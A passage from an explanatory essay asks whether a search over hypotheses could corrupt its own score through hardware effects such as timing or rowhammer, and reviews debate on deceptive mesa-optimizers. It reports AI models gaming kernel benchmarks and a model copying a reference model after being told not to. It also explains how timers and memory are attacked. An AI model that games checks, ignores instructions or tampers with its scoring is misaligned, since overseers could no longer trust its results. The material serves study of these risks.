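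The choice then depends on the phone. Suppose one design has a loss of 2.00 and answers in 40 milliseconds, while another has a loss of 2.05 and answers in 25. The first misses the limit, so the second wins. On a newer phone that runs everything in two-thirds of the time, the first design answers in about 27 milliseconds, meets the limit and wins. The search therefore selects for speed, and it would fail Byrnes's bunker test because encryption would change all the timings. This is harmless in itself, since the engineers wanted a fast model.

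The program as written determines the correct value f of a loss, but no formula determines the correct running time. The true score is how long the work took, and the recorded score is the timer's reading. A candidate can improve its recorded score through a real physical change, such as finishing sooner, or through a false measurement, such as a timer that misses part of the work. It can also finish sooner by not doing the job, in which case the timer is right but the check on the answer has failed.

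### How a time limit can change the winner

Suppose a search compares two hypotheses by their loss and stops any evaluation that takes longer than ten seconds. When another job shares the machine, each evaluation takes 50% longer.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Time on an idle machine | Time on a busy machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 8 s | 12 s |
| B | 2.3 | 5 s | 7.5 s |

Hypothesis A wins on the idle machine, where both evaluations finish, but hypothesis B wins on the busy machine because the software stops evaluating A after ten seconds. The arithmetic is correct both times, and neither hypothesis contains anything about clocks.

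A time limit could favour a hypothesis for slowing down its rivals. Suppose hypothesis C has a loss of 2.2, takes 7 seconds, and moves so much data that any program running beside it takes 50% longer. If the machine evaluates A and C together, A runs slowly until C finishes and would need about 10.3 seconds, so the software stops A at the time limit and C wins. A would win if the machine evaluated them one after the other.

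This example is invented, but people who run speed tests already guard against such interference. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's benchmark for AI-written GPU code, which tests one candidate at a time on each GPU and stops it after 300 seconds. It also fixes the chip's clock at 1,500 megahertz, because a GPU's speed may otherwise change with its temperature and power use. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar benchmark from Huawei, which instead runs a heavy calculation before timing begins so that the chip settles at its sustained speed. Both benchmarks clear the cache, a small fast memory, between timed runs. Thompson reset his chip before each test for much the same reason.

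A limit on training time has a milder effect. If Meta had stopped its largest Llama 3 run after a fixed number of hours, the midday slowdowns could have slightly reduced the number of updates and so changed the final weights. But they would not have favoured any particular weights, because they slowed training equally whatever the weights were.

### Programs bred to strain a processor

Chip makers need programs that push a processor to its limits, so they can work out how much cooling and what supply voltage it needs. *GeST* (Hadjilambrou, Das and colleagues, 2019) breeds such programs, each a loop of 15 to 50 machine instructions. The search starts with 50 random loops and runs each for about five seconds while an instrument measures the chip. It then breeds new loops from those with the highest readings, joining the first part of one parent to the last part of another and changing an instruction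 or two. After 70 to 100 generations, which take about seven hours, the loops usually strain the chip much more than ordinary programs do.

On two Arm processors, the Cortex-A15 and the Cortex-A7, the evolved loops drew more power than standard benchmarks and hand-written stress tests. The loop evolved for each processor did poorly on the other. The A7 loop had ten branch instructions, which tell the processor where to continue, and the A15 loop had one. Changing the hardware changed which program won, as one would expect of an effect produced by selection.

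On a server chip, the researchers evolved one loop scored by the chip's temperature and, for comparison, another scored by how many instructions it executed per clock cycle. The second loop executed 12 percent more instructions per cycle than the first but drew 12 percent less power. Measuring heat therefore led the search to a different program than measuring activity, an obvious stand-in for heat, would have.

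A score can also combine a physical reading with a property of the program's text. To get a hot but simple loop, Hadjilambrou and colleagues used

½ × (T − T_idle) / (T_max − T_idle) + ½ × (N − U) / N,

where T is the measured temperature, T_idle and T_max are the idle and maximum temperatures, N is the number of instructions in the loop and U is the number of different ones. The original loop used 21 different instructions out of 50, which would make (N − U)/N equal to 0.58. The new search reached the same temperature with 13, which raises that fraction to 0.74 and the whole score by 0.08.

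Programs can also disturb the supply voltage. If a loop alternates between heavy and light work at the resonant frequency of the chip's power supply, the voltage swings build up, much as a training run's power swings might excite a resonance in the grid. In *Leveraging CPU Electromagnetic Emanations for Voltage Noise Characterization*, Hadjilambrou, Das and colleagues (2018) bred such loops with no instrument connected to the processor. They scored each loop by the strength of the chip's radio emission between 50 and 200 megahertz, which a small aerial picked up from 5 to 10 centimetres away. Each loop took about 18 seconds to measure, so 60 generations of 50 loops took about 15 hours.

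On a Cortex-A72 processor, the best loops emitted most strongly at 67 megahertz. In a separate test with an artificial load, the resonance was between 66 and 72 megahertz, so the search had found the resonance using only the radio signal.

Radio emission was a stand-in for voltage noise, so the search might have found loops that emitted strong radio signals without disturbing the chip's voltage much. To rule this out, the researchers used a voltage sensor on the chip, which showed deeper dips as the radio signal grew stronger. They also lowered the supply voltage in steps until programs crashed or gave wrong results. The evolved loop failed at a voltage 20 millivolts higher than the most demanding ordinary benchmark did. On a Cortex-A53, which has no sensor for this noise, the difference was 50 millivolts. The evolved loops therefore did disturb the voltage, although these failures occurred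 only below the normal supply voltage.

The radio experiment provides a clear case of selection for an effect on the outside world, which Thompson's and Layzell's searches did not. The search kept a loop because its emission reached an aerial several centimetres away, though the loop was a short list of instructions with no representation of the aerial. The search could select for this effect only because people had put the aerial there and used its reading as the score.

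### Inputs that make a network work harder

A search can also vary the program's input while keeping the program fixed. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, searched for inputs that make a trained network use as much time or energy as possible. An attacker could use such inputs to drain a phone's battery or slow down an online service.

The genetic search starts with random sentences or images, keeps the top 10 percent in each generation, and combines and alters them to make the next. The score is either the measured delay or energy, or an estimate of energy based on the number of operations inside the network. A second search, used for images, follows gradients. Because a power meter's reading can't be differentiated, this search maximises the size of the network's internal values instead. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and inputs that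 produce fewer zeros reduce that saving.

Language models were especially vulnerable because how much they compute depends on the text. A translation system first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The rare word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, or seven with one typing error. A string of the same length that alternates letters and slashes becomes 16. Strange inputs can also produce very long translations, and every extra token of output requires more computation. For one English-to-German system, the search raised the GPU's energy use from 8.6 to 239 joules, about 28 times as much, with inputs of the same size.

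Image classifiers usually take the same number of steps for every picture. For these classifiers, the search raised energy use by only 1 to 3 percent in a simulation of a chip that skips zeros. On real GPUs, the differences were too small to measure reliably for individual images.

The most dramatic result came from Microsoft's Azure translation service, which the researchers could observe only from outside. The search scored 50-character inputs by response time and raised the delay from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. During the search, some slow inputs became fast, probably because the service had stored their translations. If so, the search's earlier queries had changed the machine that was scoring its candidates.

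Scores measured on hardware are also noisy. Shumailov and colleagues found that delay depended on the current state of the machine, whereas energy was steadier. Two servers with similar configurations sometimes differed by a factor of up to ten. Some attacks heated a GPU beyond the temperature at which it slows down to protect itself, and a few crashed its driver software. The slowdown reduced the power draw, but the task took so much longer that total energy use rose, which could improve an attacker's score.

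### Fast code and code that only seems fast

Language models now write many of the small programs, called kernels, that do the calculations on a GPU. A typical test checks a kernel's output against that of a trusted version and measures the kernel's running time. A search can then keep the fastest correct kernel and ask the model to improve it.

The Japanese company Sakana AI built a system of this kind. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times, although the median over 250 tasks was only 1.34 times. Outside analysts could not confirm the company's figures. The company then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the testing software, which sometimes let it bypass the correctness check (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

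Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel that does nothing may pass a correctness check if the testing software reads its output from memory that still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation. This can probably happen by accident. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed one result that was "way too fast" and attributed it to reused memory of this kind. In such cases the timer was accurate, since doing nothing takes very little time, but the correctness check wrongly passed the kernel.

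Nvidia's benchmark shows how much a false time can be worth. Its score is

S = 1 / (1 + (T − T₀) / (T_b − T₀)),

where T is the kernel's measured time, T_b is the time of a good existing kernel, and T₀ is a calculated minimum for the chip. Suppose T₀ is 50 microseconds and T_b is 100. A kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 75 scores 0.67. If a kernel takes 100 microseconds but hides half of its work from the timer, the software records 50 and gives it a perfect score of 1.

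Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5 percent of the submissions from AI agents for exploits. Some agents altered the timer or moved work to where the timer did not measure it, which produced false measurements. Others used less precise arithmetic than the task allowed or returned stored answers instead of calculating them again, which saved time but broke the rules of the task.

The rules are not always obvious, and a trick that counts as cheating in one test can be good engineering in another. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 28 language models rewrite 30 numerical programs for Nvidia's B300 GPU. For each program, the researchers calculated the shortest time the chip should need with the original algorithm and number format. Programs rewritten by Google's Gemini 4 Neon ran on average at twice the speed this limit allows, and those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.6 times.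 In 66 cases, models beat the limit by moving part of the work to faster circuits that use shorter numbers, which the task description had not mentioned. All 66 programs passed the accuracy check. In 26 cases, the models bypassed the researchers' build settings to reach the newest of these circuits.

Other results from the same project were less impressive than they looked. One task was to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The researchers had drawn the distances at random, and so many were zero that every shortest route had length zero. Four models produced kernels that exploited this and ran 24 to 78 times as fast as the bound allows. Hiding the checking code from the models did not prevent this, because the shortcut was in the data. When the researchers used measured Internet delays instead, no kernel for this task beat the bound.

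Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found a still simpler shortcut. One operation replaces negative numbers with zero, but the test inputs contained no negative numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the test input by its size and returned it unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. With stricter tests and a faster comparison program, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than the standard software. Not all of this fall was due to cheating. On tasks that combine several operations, the faster comparison program alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests then lowered it only to 0.85.

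Test designers have responded by isolating the timer. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in a complete system for running language models and measures how quickly that system responds. The timing software runs in a separate process, which makes it much harder to tamper with. The system must also produce accurate answers, so a kernel that skips its work should lower the accuracy.

A loophole matters more if the results also train the model that writes the code, because the reward would make exploits more common unless something checked for them. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six kinds of exploit during reinforcement learning. In one, the model called the existing operation and then passed the output through a kernel that only copied it.

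*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a speed test that comes close to model fitting, because the program being timed is a training script. A language model had to make the script run faster. It saved time by copying the finished reference model instead of training a new one. It still copied the reference model after the experimenter explicitly told it not to.

### What changes when the candidates are weights

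The searches in these experiments vary programs or inputs, and people chose time, energy or a related physical quantity as the target. A pure model-fitting search varies weights, and its score is prediction error. Adding running time to that score would often have little effect on the choice of weights. In a network of fixed design that doesn't skip any calculations, every setting of the weights requires the same number of multiplications, so all settings take almost the same time to evaluate. Designs with different numbers of layers can differ greatly in speed, so time matters more in the outer loop.

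Energy use can differ between sets of weights more easily than running time can. Hadjilambrou and colleagues found that the numbers in a processor's registers considerably affected its power use, because flipping more bits takes more energy. On chips that skip multiplications by zero, the weights also determine how many multiplications the chip can avoid.

*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can tamper with training so that the resulting model uses more energy on every input. The attack can cancel nearly all the benefit of specialised hardware, and it works even if the attacker controls only a few of the weight updates. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes a related attack, SkipSponge, which alters the weights of a trained model without retraining it.

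Of the energy experiments, these attacks are the closest to model fitting, because they choose between settings of the weights. But the attacker has to add energy use to the objective. Ordinary training has no such term, so it doesn't directly favor weights that draw more or less power. It could indirectly favor weights that draw less if low energy use happens to correlate with good predictions, but then the search keeps those weights because they predict well.

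False measurements are also much harder to produce with weights than with programs. A kernel can contain an instruction that replaces the timer, but weights only supply numbers to a program that engineers have already written, which normally gives them no way to alter the timer or the recorded loss. Weights could usually falsify the score only by making ordinary arithmetic or memory access disturb the machine itself.

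## Could a fitted model corrupt the memory that holds its own score?

A fitted model could in principle corrupt the memory that holds its own score through rowhammer, the memory fault in Byrnes's example. Ordinary programs have reached access rates that can cause it, and researchers have flipped bits in GPU memory on purpose. But a model would improve its score this way only if several unlikely things happened together, and none of the studies of faulty training runs describes such a case.

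### Why frequent access disturbs neighbouring rows

The main memory of a computer or GPU is DRAM. Each cell stores one bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to the rest of the chip. The cells form grids called banks. To read or write a cell, the chip must open, or activate, the cell's whole row, which copies the row's contents into a buffer. The chip must close that row before opening another in the same bank.

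Capacitors leak, so the memory refreshes each row, usually every 32 or 64 milliseconds, by restoring its charge. *Memory Band-Aid*, by Fiedler, Juffinger and colleagues, explains that activating a row makes cells in nearby rows leak faster. A single activation does no harm, but after thousands between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell may have lost so much charge that the chip misreads its bit. A charge represents a 1 in some cells and a 0 in others, so bits can flip in either direction.

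Researchers only partly understand the physics. *PuDHammer* (2025) mentions voltage changes and the injection and trapping of electrons as possible causes, but according to *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026), existing explanations do not account for everything measured on real chips. In a related fault, RowPress, a row that stays open for a long time flips its neighbours' bits after far fewer activations.

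### How many activations it takes

When Yoongu Kim and colleagues described rowhammer in 2014, the first bit flipped after about 139,000 activations. *MoPAC* (Vittal, Qazi and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest figure by 2020 as 4,800. Part of this drop comes from a change in method, since the 2014 figure counts activations of a single row, while the 2020 figure counts activations of each of the two rows on either side of the one where the bit flips. Fiedler and colleagues give about 7,000 for more recent tests of DDR4, a common type of computer memory. Vittal and colleagues knew of no public measurements for its successor, DDR5.

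Graphics memory has similar thresholds. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports a threshold of about 12,300 activations on Nvidia's A6000, a workstation GPU that refreshes its memory every 23 milliseconds. Reaching that threshold between refreshes takes one activation every 1.9 microseconds, and a memory bank can manage one about every 45 nanoseconds, so the memory is easily fast enough. Ordinary programs rarely come close, because processors keep frequently used data in a cache instead of fetching it from DRAM each time. Vittal and colleagues note that even 100 activations of one row are unusual in typical programs.

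The threshold depends on the access pattern and on the data in the hammered row and its neighbours, and it varies between rows of the same chip and over time (*A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model*, 2026). *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) describes tests of 54 banks, in which fewer than 10 percent of a bank's rows had bit flips at about 1.45 times the activation count that flipped bits in the weakest row. A program that barely reaches the weakest row's threshold therefore threatens only a few rows.

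### Defences in 2025 and 2026

The simplest defence is to refresh more often, which leaves less time for hammering. But the A6000's memory allows up to about 500,000 activations of a bank per refresh period, so it would have to refresh roughly forty times as often to keep every row below 12,300 activations. Fiedler and colleagues point out that even smaller increases reduce speed and increase power use without preventing attacks.

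Most memory since DDR4 uses targeted refresh instead. The chip tracks a few busy rows and refreshes their neighbours early. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), the chip typically tracks only 4 to 28 rows per bank, and attackers have bypassed this defence on DDR4 and DDR5 with carefully chosen access patterns. DDR5 adds refresh management, in which the processor's memory controller counts activations in each bank and gives the chip extra time for refreshes when the count gets high.

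A more thorough method gives every row its own activation counter. When a count approaches the threshold, the chip signals the memory controller, which pauses normal work while the chip refreshes the neighbours. Updating the counters slows every activation, and Vittal and colleagues calculate an average slowdown of 10 percent. They propose updating each counter only on a random sample of activations, which would reduce the slowdown to below 2 percent. The counters are optional, though. Fiedler and colleagues cite an experiment that flipped bits even on systems with row counters, but this is hard to reconcile with GPUHammer (2025), which reports no known commercial system that had adopted them.

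Error-correcting codes (ECC) repair flips after they occur. The memory stores check bits with the data, probably one check byte for every 16 bytes on the workstation GPUs in these studies. The usual code can correct one flipped bit in such a group and detect two. If three flip, it may "correct" the wrong bit and pass on false data without warning.

*ρHammer* (2025) reports no pattern that flipped bits on the DDR5 modules tested and credits the newer defences, but other researchers have flipped bits on DDR5. In response to one such demonstration, AMD recommended using ECC memory, refreshing it more often and not allowing refreshes to be postponed. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, reported that AMD slowed down DDR5 memory in October 2026 as a further precaution, although there had been no known incidents outside research.

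### Ordinary programs that hammer

Until 2022, the only programs shown to hammer memory hard enough to risk flipping a bit were ones written to do so. *MOESI-prime* (Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary benchmark programs also did this on a major cloud provider's servers.

The servers had two Intel processors, each with its own memory and caches, and either processor could use the other's memory. When a program runs on both, one processor may keep changing a value that the other keeps reading. Intel's rules for keeping the caches consistent require the first processor to write each new value back to DRAM before the other can have a copy. Thousands of these writes in quick succession activate the same row repeatedly. The hardware adds to the problem by keeping a record in DRAM of which data the other processor may have changed, and by sometimes starting to read from DRAM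 before checking whether the read is needed.

Loughlin and colleagues attached an instrument to one memory module and recorded the highest number of activations any row received in a 64-millisecond window. They compared runs spread over both processors with runs confined to one.

| Program | Both processors | One processor |
|---|---|---|
| memcached (stores data for quick retrieval) | 21,917 | 6,349 |
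| terasort (sorts large datasets) | 39,031 | 8,369 |
| Test program that only writes and reads shared data | over 250,000 | 129 |

The most vulnerable modules of the time could flip a bit after about 20,000 activations, and both ordinary programs exceeded that number. The true peaks were probably higher, because the instrument could monitor only one of the server's many modules.

However, Loughlin and colleagues measured only access rates and reported no flipped bits. They also say targeted refresh can protect the neighbours of the one or two busy rows they saw in a single benchmark. They were more worried about many programs hammering at once, and about future memory with lower thresholds. Their remedy adds two states to the rules for shared data so the hardware can skip unnecessary writes. In simulations, it reduced peak activation rates by 71 to 77 percent compared with Intel-style rules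 and hardly affected speed.

The study shows that a program can reach dangerous hammering rates by accident, but the rates depended on how the program shared data and which processors it ran on. A training program that shared data in the same way would hammer the same row whatever its weights were, so the hammering alone would not favour any hypothesis.

### Faults in GPU memory

Large training runs keep most of their data in GPU memory. Until 2025, nobody had flipped bits in a separate graphics card's memory by hammering it. GPUHammer tested four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC turned off, for about 30 hours each, and found eight bits that flipped. The same tests found none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU often used for training.

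They then used some of these flips to damage image classifiers. The damage depended almost entirely on which bit of a weight flipped. In a 16-bit weight, a few exponent bits set the rough size and others set the precise value. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 could make the weight tens of thousands of times as large, and one such flip cut a classifier's accuracy from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Flips in the less important bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

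A year later, the attack had become much stronger. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation models with ECC off. These included 387 pairs and two triples that were too close together for ECC to correct. ECC would have detected the pairs but could have missed the triples. With ECC on, an A6000 crashed about once an hour, and the researchers also found a triple flip that silently corrupted data. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers supplied such cards with ECC off by default, because ECC can slow them by up to 10 percent.

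The largest training runs use GPUs with HBM, a different kind of memory made of stacked layers of DRAM. The GPUThor researchers found no flips on the one HBM card they tested, and *GPUBreach* reported no known successful attack on server GPUs with HBM. But HBM may not be immune. Tests on HBM2 chips outside a GPU found a rowhammer threshold of around 20,000 activations. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) also found a different kind of disturbance in HBM2, although only with refresh switched off for one to four seconds, far longer than normal.

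### Silent errors in real training runs

Training runs suffer from silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six to silent corruption. That is one every nine days, or about one per 400 GPU-years. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These figures include only errors that engineers noticed. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta found the problem in about one machine in 1,000 across its data centres.

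The usual cause is a defective chip, not hammering. Ma and colleagues explain that such defects often appear only at certain loads or temperatures, or after long use. Some of the 15 faulty servers they studied passed their initial checks and began to fail after being used for training. On the worst server, 2.9 percent of the values in one part of the forward calculation were wrong. On several others the share was below one in a hundred million, and three made no errors in that test. The errors came in bursts. On the two worst servers they peaked in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts extra load on the system.

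ECC does not help when a chip miscalculates, since it can only protect the wrong result once it is in memory. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that catches some of these errors by looking for implausible values inside the network. In tests on two small language models, it caught 71 and 63 percent of the faults that researchers introduced into the forward calculation, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. For faults that affected only ten numbers, it caught 43 and 41 percent. Such a detector would probably miss a flip in the stored loss, because the network's internal values would all be correct.

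### What a model would need in order to benefit

For rowhammer to improve a model's score, the model's weights would have to affect how the machine accesses its memory. Those accesses would have to hit a row next to a vulnerable one often enough to flip a bit in a value that matters to the search. The flip would have to raise the score, and happen again when the search rescored the same weights.

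In most networks, the values of the weights have little influence on memory access, because the program reads all the weights in the same order regardless. It also reads too much data to hammer any one row. An H100 can read its entire 80 GB memory in about 24 milliseconds, so a program that works steadily through it activates each row only a few times between refreshes.

Some designs do let the weights decide what the program reads. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network chooses which of several large blocks of weights, called experts, will process each word. A model could in principle choose the same expert repeatedly. A 100 MB expert would be too large for the cache, but an H100 needs about 30 microseconds to read that much memory, so it could read the expert only about 1,000 times in 32 milliseconds. If each reading activated every row once, that would be a twentieth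 of the HBM2 threshold. A much smaller expert would stay in the cache, so the GPU would rarely need to read it from DRAM.

The weights could also matter as stored data. In the GPUThor tests, more than half of the flips occurred when the vulnerable row held only ones and the hammered row only zeros. Two sets of weights might therefore cause different flips even if the program accessed memory in the same way. The flips would still require a source of hammering, such as the kind of data sharing that Loughlin and colleagues found.

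Few values in memory would help a model if they changed, and changing the recorded loss would help most. A bit flip in a weight just produces a different hypothesis, which the search then scores correctly. A flip in the training text might change the right answer to the one the model guessed, but this would barely lower the loss, which is averaged over a large batch. In a batch of a million words, reducing the loss on one word from 10 to 0 lowers the average by only 0.00001.

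Even if a flip hit the stored loss, the result would depend on which bit changed. Suppose a loss of 2.3 is stored in float32. Of the 32 possible single-bit flips, 13 would lower it, but only four would lower it by more than 1 percent. Those four would change it to about 2.27, 2.05, −2.3 and practically 0. In a large run, the flip would also have to hit the right copy of the loss. If 16,384 GPUs each calculate a loss and the program averages the results, changing one GPU's loss from 2.3 to 0 lowers the average by only 0.00014.

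A flip that happened only once would help the model only until the search scored the same weights again and got the true loss. An outer loop that scores each checkpoint only once could still select one because of a false score. Backpropagation would not reinforce even a repeated flip, because it doesn't use the recorded loss to calculate the gradient.

### One in 20 billion

A simple calculation shows how small a target the loss is. A memory of 80 GB holds 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits, and the recorded loss takes up 32 of them. If one bit flips and every bit is equally likely to be the one, the chance that it belongs to the loss is

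32 / (6.4 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or one in 20 billion. For the four flips that would lower a loss of 2.3 by more than 1 percent, it is one in 160 billion.

Testing many candidates gives a search many chances to corrupt its stored loss, but they don't help much. Suppose one random bit flipped during every test, which is far more often than in any real training run. Even with about a million tests per step, as in the largest int8 experiment, the search would need around 20,000 steps on average before a flip hit the memory holding the loss.

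The calculation assumes that flips land at random, which is reasonable for stray particles from space but not for rowhammer. The same weak cells tend to flip each time, and a program often puts its data in the same place each time it runs. GPUHammer found that large blocks of GPU memory usually keep the same physical location. If the loss sits on a weak cell beside a busy row, it may therefore be wrong repeatedly, while on most machines it will never be wrong. The figure of one in 20 billion doesn't measure how often a particular badly placed loss would flip.

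On the weakest card in the GPUThor tests, roughly one bit in 22,000 flipped under deliberate attack with ECC off. If the weak cells were spread evenly, the 32 bits that store a loss would include a weak cell in about one case in 700. Among thousands of such cards, several would probably store the loss on a weak cell, but that cell would flip only if something hammered the row next to it.

A repeated bit flip could change which hypothesis wins even if the weights did nothing to cause the flip. Suppose a weak memory cell holds the bit that adds 0.25 to a loss of 2.3, and that bit always drops from 1 to 0 before the search reads it, so the loss is recorded as 2.05. A rival with a loss of 2.2 already has a 0 in that position, so its score stays the same and it loses to the worse candidate, even though both use the memory in the same way. ECC would normally correct this flip.

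Deliberate targeting fits the assumption of randomness even less well. In the GPUHammer attack, the researchers found which cells were weak, then arranged for another program's data to occupy them. Their chance of success depended on how well they could control where that data was placed, and hardly at all on the size of the memory. The same would be true of a model that tried to corrupt its own score.

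## Could a hypothesis inside the search act on the hardware on purpose?

A model that corrupted its own score on purpose would have planned that effect, even though the search that produced it has no aims and only compares scores or follows gradients. AI safety researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether such a search could return a model that has aims. Recent experiments give some evidence of what trained models represent about themselves.

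### How a search without aims could produce them

Natural selection is the usual precedent for a process without goals producing something that has them. As Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), evolution selected humans only for reproducing, but humans now have drives of their own. Creatures with drives spread because they left more offspring.

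Something similar could happen when a search fits text. Suppose the training data include records of chess games between strong players, and the model must predict the next move. A model that uses only how common each move is will do fairly well, but one that internally tries several moves and compares the resulting positions will probably do better, so the search will tend to keep it. Researchers call a trained model that itself searches over options by some criterion a mesa-optimizer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that every competent predictor will be one to some degree, because it cannot model the whole world in equal detail and has to choose which parts to model more closely.

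A reader of the 2022 post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* objected that engineers make predictions by fitting a model to past observations and then extrapolating. In the reader's view, this debate often wrongly starts by imagining a finished agent that is trapped in a box and ordered to predict. The reply was that the best-fitting model may well be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses steps by their expected results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

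Even if that is right, it doesn't settle which options the model chooses between. The chess model picks moves on a simulated board, and the rows of memory that store the board play no part in the choice.

### Byrnes's two steps

Byrnes thinks mesa-optimizers are hard to avoid in predictive learners and mostly harmless. A network might have several ways to process a passage, estimate which will give the best guess, and use that one. If it estimates badly, for example by always using the method that worked on the previous passage, it will make poor guesses about unfamiliar text until training corrects it. Byrnes regards this as a lack of capability rather than a danger.

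The argument for safety has two steps. First, training on fixed data will produce a model that does only within-universe processing, in which no operation is chosen for its anticipated effects outside the algorithm. Second, such a model is not dangerous. Byrnes called the first step a low-confidence hunch and was much surer of the second.

The first step depends on what training can build gradually. Byrnes counts a behaviour as incentivised if doing a little of it improves the score and doing more improves the score further. Reinforcement learning often incentivises planning in this sense. A robot that looks one step ahead earns slightly more reward, and looking two steps ahead earns more again, so training can turn a crude planner into a good one. But a model that guesses the next word of an old text gains nothing from starting to consider how its own processing affects the outside world,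 because the word is already fixed and a vague idea that some memory accesses disturb others doesn't help to guess it.

The second step concerns the model's internal workings as well as its answers. If running the model takes a billion low-level instructions, the reasons for all billion must have nothing to do with their effects on the outside world. Such a model wouldn't take extra computing power or stop anyone from switching it off, except by a very unlikely accident. This is true almost by definition, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the first step.

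### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger objected that training can produce a property without rewarding it. He was mainly worried about deceptive models, which have some other goal and predict well during training only because this helps them keep that goal. Such a model might emerge because it is a simple way to get a good score, and training tends to find simple solutions.

Byrnes first answered that two explanations can be true at once. The weights may have their values because they form the simplest solution, while the model still performs a particular operation because of its expected effect on the world. Hubinger accepted this but thought it weakened Byrnes's first step, which had considered only whether such operations improve the score and had left out simplicity.

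Byrnes then questioned whether the deceptive model would be simpler. The idea is plausible for a robot that manufactures widgets, which needs a good planner anyway to negotiate with suppliers, substitute materials and repair itself. The simplest high-scoring model might therefore combine that planner with a very simple goal, such as turning all its camera pixels white, and do its job only as a means to that goal. But fitting old text doesn't require planning in the real world, so Byrnes argued that a model without a planner would score just as well and be simpler.

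This example uses invented numbers to show where the two disagree. Suppose a description of the world takes 1,000 units of information, a planner takes 50, the aim of predicting the data takes 10, and some simpler aim takes 5.

| Model | If prediction needs no planner | If prediction needs a planner anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Plain predictor | 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 | 1,000 + 50 + 10 = 1,060 |
| Deceptive planner | 1,000 + 50 + 5 = 1,055 | 1,000 + 50 + 5 = 1,055 |

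The plain predictor is simpler in the first case, and the deceptive planner is simpler in the second. Byrnes raised the second possibility, suggesting that planning might require little beyond the abilities that prediction already needs, such as building models of the world and searching over strategies. Hubinger confirmed that this was basically the objection. Byrnes was inclined to disagree but wasn't certain, and neither could measure the real quantities.

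Two years later, *Conditioning Predictive Models*, whose first author is Hubinger, moved partway towards Byrnes's conclusion for a different reason. It argues that almost all the difficulty of predicting text lies in understanding the world, which a deceptive model must also do. The aim of predicting is very simple, much simpler than an aim such as satisfying human preferences. If the aim of predicting took 4 units in the example instead of 10, the plain predictor would be simpler in both cases, with 1,054 units against 1,055 in the second.

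One complication the paper describes is that a predictor also needs a rule for how events in the world turn into training data, including in odd situations where nobody is collecting any. A deceptive planner could do without a built-in rule and work out, whenever necessary, which guess would best serve its own goal. If the rule took 3 units, the deceptive planner would be simpler again in the second case.

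There are two other reasons to expect deception to appear later in predictors than in reinforcement learners. Understanding its own situation helps a model only slightly in predicting text, and the score doesn't directly reward long-term plans. According to the paper, neither protection is likely to be permanent. A model that understands its own situation can better predict text about AI companies or text by other AI systems. Models also have to represent long-term plans to predict people, and later training could repurpose those representations.

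The paper raises the concern that a predictor good at managing its own time and attention might begin to treat the rest of the world as another resource for making predictions. The memory and power supply of its own machine would be an obvious place to start. The paper suggests that behavioural tests would have trouble distinguishing such a model from one that correctly draws the boundary between managing its own thinking and using the rest of the world, unless the tests misled the model about its situation.

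### Shimi's objections

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, shared Byrnes's intuition but tried to argue against it. Shimi first objected that a good predictor of general text has to learn how computation can affect the world, because some of the text describes security exploits or discusses this question.

Byrnes agreed, but thought that a model could have this knowledge and still represent the universe as if from outside. It could correctly predict which memory attack a researcher will publish without representing its own processing steps as physical events. This is at least coherent, since a program that calculates the Earth's orbit also predicts the motion of the computer it runs on without referring to that computer. Shimi found the idea confusing, though, and Byrnes did not explain what would keep a highly capable model from connecting this knowledge to its own processing.

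Shimi also asked whether a model with this knowledge would use it. A deceptive model would have a reason to, so the answer depends on how the disagreement with Hubinger is resolved.

The last objection was that Byrnes often turned a safety problem into a capability problem and then assumed that a capable system would solve it. An agent might emerge inside the model early in training, before the system had learned to guard against such agents. If the agent gained control and became deceptive, good training scores would no longer indicate how the model would behave afterwards. Byrnes agreed that safe motivations would have to develop before dangerous abilities, and wished for a better way to avoid such races.

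### A simulated person who tries to break out

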